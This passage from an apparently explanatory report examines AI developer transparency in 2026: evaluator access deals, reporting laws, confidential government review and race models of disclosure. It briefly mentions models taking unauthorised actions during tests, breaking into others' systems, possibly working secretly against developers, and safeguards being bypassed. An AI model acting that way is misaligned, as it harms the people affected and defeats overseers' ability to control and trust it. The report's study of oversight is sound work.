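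Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

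According to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8. Reuters published its story on October 13. The next day, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. On October 15, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that met much of this proposal.

Both companies disputed the account from Reuters' sources. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that in its current talks with evaluators it already knew, the evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential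 information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic's reply concerned its current conversations, so the company may still have asked for more control a week earlier. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The contract is firmer evidence than anonymous accounts, but it shows what developers had already agreed with evaluators rather than what they were asking for in October.

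The story probably did not prompt Anthropic's change. Anthropic announced its arrangement two days after the story appeared, but Reuters' own source said the change had been made by October 8, before publication. The prospect of publication could have mattered if reporters contacted the company before that date, but nothing in the public record shows that they did.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Amodei had made a public promise and needed a respected evaluator to help him keep it, so METR could bargain for better terms. Negotiators also often start by asking for more than they expect to get. And Semafor had reported on September 9, before Amodei's promise, that Anthropic would give "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents. The story may have affected the final wording or the announcement date, but Anthropic had probably settled most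 of the arrangement before it appeared.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator access, which Reuters described after the October 15 announcement. The tier determines what an evaluator can see and whether the evaluator needs permission to publish.

| Tier | Access | Approval to publish | Redactions | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Required | Anthropic can refuse to approve the report | SecureBio |
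| Second | More information | Not required | Anthropic can require them, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Not required | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It can't veto what the METR employees say about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR also says its report will describe the limits on its work.

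Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The last two exclusions could matter a lot. A company's lawyers often direct its investigation of a serious incident, which can make the resulting documents privileged. A model's architecture can affect how well people can monitor its reasoning, the issue OpenAI's dismissed researchers had campaigned on.

The first tier gives the public weaker assurance. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review, so it has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. If an evaluator in this tier publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing important or Anthropic withheld approval.

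Anthropic has reason to be careful with organisations it doesn't know well, because evaluators who hold the secrets of several developers are an attractive target. Even METR, which describes its precautions in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) and tests its security at least once a year, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR reports in its *Updates* that it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

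### What METR has published since

METR published four relevant reports in the three weeks after the announcement. On October 20 it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. On October 22 it described its tests of OpenAI's monitoring system. On November 5 it published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and a review of the risk report's section on that subject.

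None of these is a clear test of the new terms, because all four continue kinds of work METR was already doing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the November assessment began well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment still shows what can happen when an evaluator has very good access and the developer has a broad right to redact.

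METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It received test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and staff survey results, and interviewed about 15 key employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, although it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR thought the company's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

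METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, but it couldn't overrule the redactions.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one, because METR was already worried about the speed of progress. But it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares, and outsiders can't judge how much of the missing material would have helped a rival.

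Despite the redactions, METR reached conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. METR, which had read both the public and private versions of the August risk report, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reported. The public also learned that Anthropic had trained three unreleased models between July and October. Staff using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure came from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence of real productivity, but it suggests that staff believed the model greatly sped up their work.

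Readers had to trust METR's judgement on the questions where the evidence was hardest to interpret. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but said its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Other experts might have interpreted the same data differently. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let legislators examine the evidence without publishing it.

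Secrecy was less of a problem for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Developers may be more willing to let outsiders describe how an agent could misbehave than how the company makes progress so quickly.

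### OpenAI's arrangements with assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has different access and a different task, as Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports.
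- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. It will publish some of what it learns.

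Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

The rules on conversations with staff are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Some of the most important facts about a company, such as whether a manager dismissed a spoken warning, may be hard to establish without relying on what staff say. Before the Hugging Face attack, employees reportedly gave executives spoken warnings about monitoring.

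OpenAI also approves in advance which staff Apollo can talk to. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint against the company is unlikely to want it involved, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers partly over their contact with outsiders.

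Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI could approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the article's criticism.

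Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said that during his last week at OpenAI he watched auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The agreements are new, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader second assessment in early 2027.

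Evaluators and researchers have proposed stricter standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly whether the evidence supports them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months, and clear procedures for escalating urgent concerns. OpenAI's four short engagements do not provide continuous scrutiny, and none directly examines whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety rules. Mowshowitz considers this omission especially important.

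An evaluation can also be inaccurate even when the evaluator is free to publish it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from tests about how a model will behave outside them. Readers may therefore give an independent report more weight than its methods justify.

### What the law makes public

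The arrangements with evaluators are voluntary, so a developer can narrow or end them. Reporting laws require a minimum of disclosure whether or not a developer is willing, but much of the information goes only to officials.

| Law | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report on each new frontier model; anonymised annual information on incidents | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
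| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Full safety framework and model reports; incident reports; technical documents on request | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

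Developers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's deadlines are for a first report, which the developer can add to later. Under all three regimes, developers can leave trade secrets out of what they publish.

Anthropic had identified all three of its 2026 breaches by July 24 and told the public on July 30. If the laws had covered these incidents, New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by about July 27, while California's deadline would have been August 8. A short deadline helps a regulator warn other companies sooner, but the first report may contain mistakes. Neither deadline would have helped during the three months before Anthropic noticed the earliest breach.

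Massachusetts has considered adding the independent checks that the California and New York laws lack. One version of a bill there would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, require public reports on the findings, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Axios reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that Anthropic endorsed that version and OpenAI later endorsed one without those provisions. Requiring an evaluator's findings to be published would make part of the bargaining that took place in October unnecessary, but legislators would still have to decide what developers could redact.

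### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which gave it legal duties to investors as well as to regulators. Under US securities law, a company must describe the main risks to its business in its prospectus and then report regularly on its finances and risks. The duty mainly covers material information, meaning facts a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors can sue if the company misleads them.

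A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

The rule is poorly suited to the agent incidents of 2026. It concerns threats to a company's own systems and the information in them, so it might not apply when a company's model breaks into someone else's systems. Anthropic might still have to tell investors about such a break-in if it expected large legal costs or lost sales. But it could judge that a dangerous near miss in an internal test was not material because it cost the company almost nothing.

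Securities law may do more to make Anthropic's existing statements accurate. METR found that the public version of a risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. A gap like that is riskier for a listed company, because shareholders could argue that the company misled them about something important. That risk could lead the company to disclose more carefully, or lead its lawyers to replace specific statements with general warnings that are hard to prove false. Embedded evaluators may also learn facts that would move the share price, and insider trading law forbids them to profit from them.

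### Reviews that only governments see

Governments used to publish more about the models they tested. In November 2024 the US and British AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint test of a model before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 90% of the easiest hacking tasks and 36% of those at apprentice level. The institutes also disclosed that testers had bypassed its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused. They could report this weakness without publishing instructions for exploiting it.

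The US government handled a similar problem differently in June 2026. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, privately warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that the government would impose export controls, which in practice forced Anthropic to take the models offline.

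Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. Two federal agencies said its changes weren't good enough, so it made more. The models returned on July 1, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Much of this account comes from an unnamed US official.

Cybersecurity experts later argued in an open letter that other leading models had the same flaw. The flaw could still have been harmful. The official said the government had run its own tests, and the agencies evidently thought it needed fixing. But if the experts were right, the government had no obvious reason to suspend one company's models and leave its competitors' on sale. Independent experts could challenge the decision only after officials had acted. OpenAI, which was waiting to release a model of its own, did not know what the government and Anthropic were discussing.

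In the same month, President Trump ordered officials to create a system for reviewing frontier models. They presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies at the White House on August 4, and the companies agreed to it. The government did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, pieced together what it reportedly contains:

- Developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release.
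- It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither condition clearly.
- It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most.
- The government will keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who uses them. The developer's own staff may have only limited access during the review.

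The last provision could briefly restrict internal deployment, which most reporting laws barely address. But the framework asks for models nearly ready for release, so a developer could use a model internally for months before any review. The June order also allows officials to classify the tests used to determine which models qualify, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

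Anthropic's decision in September not to submit its latest model to the British AI Security Institute raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models, Semafor reported. A month earlier, the institute had published an account of unauthorised actions by two models during its tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to avoid further bad publicity. But if developers choose a reviewer that keeps its rules secret over one that publishes its findings, the public learns less, even if the tests are equally thorough.

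### Arguments for and against confidential review

The best argument for confidentiality is that it lets a government examine details that nobody should publish. Officials can compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence about attackers, and have a company fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. Publishing the exact tests would also let developers train their models to pass them. Companies may be more candid with a reviewer who won't publish their worst result, although outsiders can't easily verify this.

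Confidential review can produce a safety decision faster than public pressure. The June suspension took effect within hours, and Anthropic could not reverse it by waiting for attention to fade. In the earlier comparison, a government that can impose such a suspension adds a large loss, L, even when customers never learn what happened.

But nobody outside can correct a reviewer who makes a mistake or favours one company. In the dispute over Amazon's warning, for example, experts who knew about rival models could have told officials about the wider problem earlier. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, described the framework as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers can't prepare for thresholds they haven't seen, and customers may prefer models that appear to have the government's approval.

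The public also can't tell whether the government is doing its job. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Organisations on the left and right later wrote to ask for the rulebook's release, warning of "a loss of public trust". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people could see and question its work.

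Most of these objections concern the rules, while the case for secrecy mainly concerns the evidence. The government could publish who must submit a model, how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a developer can appeal, without revealing test questions or weaknesses. It could also announce each review's outcome and the general reason for it, as the American and British institutes did in 2024. Officials would still have to keep some thresholds vague if the exact figures would reveal what they knew about an attacker's abilities.

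## What disclosure tells rivals

When a developer publishes something about its models, its competitors read it too. The earlier cost comparison counted ground lost to rivals as part of C, the cost of a safety measure, and treated C as fixed, but news about a competitor can change C. Suppose a developer is willing to run a month of extra tests because they cost 40 and skipping them would cost 55. If it then learns a competitor is about to release a better model, the same month might cost 60, and it will skip the tests even though outsiders can see as much as before.

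A race is a competition that rewards whoever finishes first and in which caution slows competitors down. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out when information makes a race more dangerous. They reach different answers, mainly because they assume different things about what the competitors learn.

### A race in which everyone knows who is ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works properly.

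A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team dislikes a rival's win. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − D to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

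s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

Subtracting s from both sides gives −se ≥ −D, or s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing the race, so it chooses

s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1

In the paper's model, when e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 or more lets the leader take every precaution. With a lead of 0.1, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.1 to draw level, which would be worth 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.2, also 0.1, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking.

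The leading team cuts safety just enough to make overtaking it pointless, so the second team never wins. The second team still determines how dangerous the race is, because the leader must cut safety further when its lead is smaller.

### Three levels of information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that differences in capability matter a lot and a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety. With n teams, the safety levels are as follows, each capped at 1:

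- **No team knows any capability, including its own.** Every team chooses s = μ/(en).
- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The leader chooses s = D/e.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
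|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

AI development is safest when teams don't know how close the race is, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety will help them win. For such a team, cutting corners certainly makes its own AI more dangerous but has only a small chance of changing the result. A team that knows it is weak has a better reason to take that risk.

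When teams know only their own capabilities, the strongest team still wins, so the risk is high only if every team is weak. When they know everyone's capabilities, the risk is high whenever the two best teams are close, even if both are very strong. As capability becomes more important, the teams are much less likely to all be weak, but the top two are still fairly often close. Public information is then more dangerous than private information. It can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters less, as in the third row of the table.

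Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information raises the risk, but most of the increase in these examples comes from teams learning their own capabilities. In 2013 they could argue that researchers were effectively ignorant of those capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 test their own models all the time, so a disclosure to rivals moves them from the fourth column of the table towards the fifth, where the risk is higher in two rows, lower in one and unchanged in one. The model only weakly supports the claim that developers should keep their capabilities secret from one another.

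The model also leaves out people who might punish a reckless developer by resigning, suing or cancelling a subscription. Disclosure in the model therefore has none of the benefits that earlier sections considered.

### How much luck affects the result

In this first model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Each state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. If one state's performance is ahead by g, its chance of winning is

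1 / (1 + exp(−mg))

The race's decisiveness, m, measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 has about a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. As m becomes extremely large, the leader's safety level approaches D/e, the same as before.

In 1939 and 1940, for example, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could finish a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending.

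Emery-Xu and colleagues compare unknown, private and public capabilities, and find that revealing a rival's capability has two opposing effects on safety. If states learn that they are far apart in capability, the weaker one sees little point in cutting corners and the stronger one has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both have reason to sacrifice safety for a small advantage.

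Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In a highly decisive race between hostile states, a small cut in safety can determine the winner, so public information is more dangerous than private information. If luck plays a larger part, the same cut gives much less advantage, and two closely matched states that know they are close both become more careful. Under private information, much of the danger comes from states that fear they are behind, and a modest increase in the role of luck reassures them less. In one simulation with enmity at 0.9, public information became more dangerous than private information once decisiveness (m) rose above about 6. Having no information was never more dangerous than having private information.

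Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness about capabilities early in a new field, and keeping them private when the race is nearly over or the research is well understood. This advice is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured m, and developers may disagree about how close the race is to ending. Developers act on what they believe, so a company that publicly predicts when it will automate AI research may lead its rivals to think the race is almost decided, even if the prediction is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may increase risk.

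The calming effect of a large gap is also uncertain. In an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, a larger gap makes a race more dangerous if enmity is high. A state that considers defeat intolerable may gamble because it is far behind.

### Publishing abilities, methods and safety findings

Both models treat information as a fact about how strong each competitor is. A developer can also publish its methods, which help rivals become stronger, or its safety findings, which help them avoid accidents. In 2017, Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that these kinds of openness have different consequences:

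- **Capabilities.** News of what a model can do tells rivals where they stand. Bostrom thought this kind of openness could possibly intensify competition.
- **Methods.** Source code and scientific results let rivals catch up. If competitors are nearly level when advanced AI arrives, the winner may have to be a developer that rejects any safety measure that costs time or performance.
- **Safety measures and goals.** Bostrom thought openness about these was probably beneficial. It lets outsiders contribute to safety work and see what a developer is planning.

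The formula s = D/e supports his concern about methods. If e = 0.5 and a publication reduces the leader's advantage, D, from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety level, s, falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The leader takes more risk because it has less room to be careful, even though the rival may not intend to be reckless.

Developers can't keep all their methods secret. Bostrom pointed out that researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs, and many prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. A company that forbids publication might therefore struggle to hire researchers. Copying an idea also takes time, so a developer can publish a method and still keep a brief lead.

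Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches a more favourable conclusion about sharing methods in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan studies a period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab.

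Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total risk before a lab would accept it. For competing labs, the minimum reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In an example with three labs (N = 3), the labs discount future earnings at 0.25% a month (r), and the prize is half of what the industry stands to gain (π = 0.5). κ, which measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, is 0.075. A lab would then accept a month's delay only if it reduced cumulative hazard, the running total of danger over time, by at least about 8.3%. Under a single rule that set the same pace for all three labs, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify the delay.

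The difference has two causes. A lab that speeds up can take the prize from its rivals, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from that. It also gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but adds only a third of the danger that all three labs would add by speeding up together.

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none could win the prize by moving faster. A lab could also no longer gain time without a proportional increase in risk, because its extra research would bring every lab's progress forward a little and raise the danger they share.

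| | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, or ideal sharing | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that competing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller improvement. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all the output.

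Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of the ideal. If developers publish after a delay, each keeps a head start during the delay. If they keep some research private, they have a reason to race on that part. Foreign competitors can also read what domestic labs publish, a possibility the model does not include.

The model also assumes that three labs sharing their work advance at the speed of their average research effort. In practice they might progress faster than any one of them could alone, because they would avoid duplicating work, a benefit of openness that Bostrom mentions. Labs might still spend much less on research if it gave them no advantage, but the model probably overstates how much sharing would slow them.

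Gan and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different degrees of publication. Bostrom worries about publication that narrows the gap between rivals but leaves a large reward for finishing first. Gan shows what could happen if publication were so complete that nobody could finish first. A developer that publishes a few methods, months late, while its rivals publish nothing is much closer to Bostrom's case.

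### Seeing a rival stop

Developers can also learn about one another's safety decisions. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and examine what two such firms would do.

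In one model, two firms each keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop only if the other does. If both can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm can stop first knowing that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

If firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing, a firm that stops may find that its rival continues for a long time. Racing forever can then become the best response to a rival that does the same, and if both do, a disaster is certain eventually. Faster news can prevent this, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

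That temptation matters most when the firms have only moderate trust in each other, meaning that each thinks the other might be a company that never stops. Better visibility can at first make an early stop harder, because firms then lose little by waiting for confirmation. It helps again only when news travels very quickly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore don't support the rule that more transparency always makes it easier to slow down.

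Real pauses are less informative than those in the model because developers can reverse them. News that OpenAI had ended its September 2026 pause came three weeks late, so a rival that had slowed down in response to the pause could have lost that time to a competitor it believed was still paused. Announcing restarts as promptly as pauses would reduce that risk without revealing anything about how to build an AI model.

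### An experiment on falling behind

All these results describe what perfectly calculating competitors would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed 338 people, recruited online and paired as rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental currency.

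Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% behaved no more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

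The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When a player was level with their opponent and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%.

The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The study's title is therefore stronger than its data can support.

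The experiment also can't show that disclosure causes recklessness. Every player could see their opponent's choices, earnings, risk and position, so there was no comparison group with less information. A version in which some pairs couldn't see each other's progress would test the race models much more directly.

The results only partly fit the models. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a competitor that is far behind to stop cutting corners, but players in the experiment were rarely too far behind to catch up. A player one step behind could catch up in two rounds by choosing unsafe development while the opponent chose safe development. The finding may apply to two developers with similar AI models, but it is weaker evidence about a developer that is years behind.

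A company is also very different from a player in a short online game. A developer has staff who can object, lawyers who worry about liability, and more than one rival. It doesn't know its competitors' exact positions, and its accidents can hurt other people. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge several of these limits. The imitation result is still plausible for firms, because managers often justify a risk by pointing out that a competitor has already taken it.

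### How rivals responded to real announcements

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and let its own programme fall behind schedule. President Eisenhower then made the programme a priority, and the country launched a satellite in January 1958 after a failed attempt in December. This fits the model's prediction that a competitor speeds up when it learns the race is close.

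South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret. It completed its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race among its rivals. Secrecy may have helped, but the country also had few rivals that could have built such weapons quickly.

The missile race is a less convincing example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". This unverifiable boast may have helped to start the race. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. According to the model, learning of such a lead should have calmed the United States, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

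OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, the following February. Google had already built similar language models, so it probably learned less about OpenAI's technology from ChatGPT than about how many people wanted such a product. In the race models, evidence of demand raises the value of winning without changing who is ahead. A popular product launch can therefore speed up a race even if the developer publishes no technical details.

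In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best at solving problems step by step. DeepSeek let anyone download it and published a paper describing how it had trained the model. Within days Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Rivals had learned both that DeepSeek was close and how it had caught up. In the first race model, that combination is the most likely to shrink a leader's safety margin. But an earlier release doesn't prove that OpenAI ran fewer tests, since the company may already have had finished products ready to release. Both cases are good evidence that news of a rival's capabilities affects when developers release products, but much weaker evidence that it makes them less careful.

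OpenAI's account of the 2026 Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar breaches. The account gave Anthropic no better way to build a model, and it gave rivals no obvious reason to take more risk.

Some safety news also reveals capabilities, as the leaked report about Astra's design did. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was likewise a warning to the public that dangerous abilities might arrive sooner, and to other labs that they might be falling behind.

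### What to publish and what to withhold

A developer can tell the public a lot about its conduct without helping rivals build stronger models. Applied to the main kinds of information about a developer, the models and cases suggest the following division:

| Information | What rivals could learn from it | What the public should see | What only officials and evaluators should see |
|---|---|---|---|
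| Accidents, failed safeguards and repairs | Where to look for the same fault | A prompt account of what happened and what changed | Instructions that would help an attacker |
| The start and end of pauses and delays | Whether they can slow down without losing as much ground | Both dates and the general reason | Details of the model involved |
| Dangerous abilities of a released model | Little that they couldn't discover by testing it | Test results and their limits | Ways around the safeguards |
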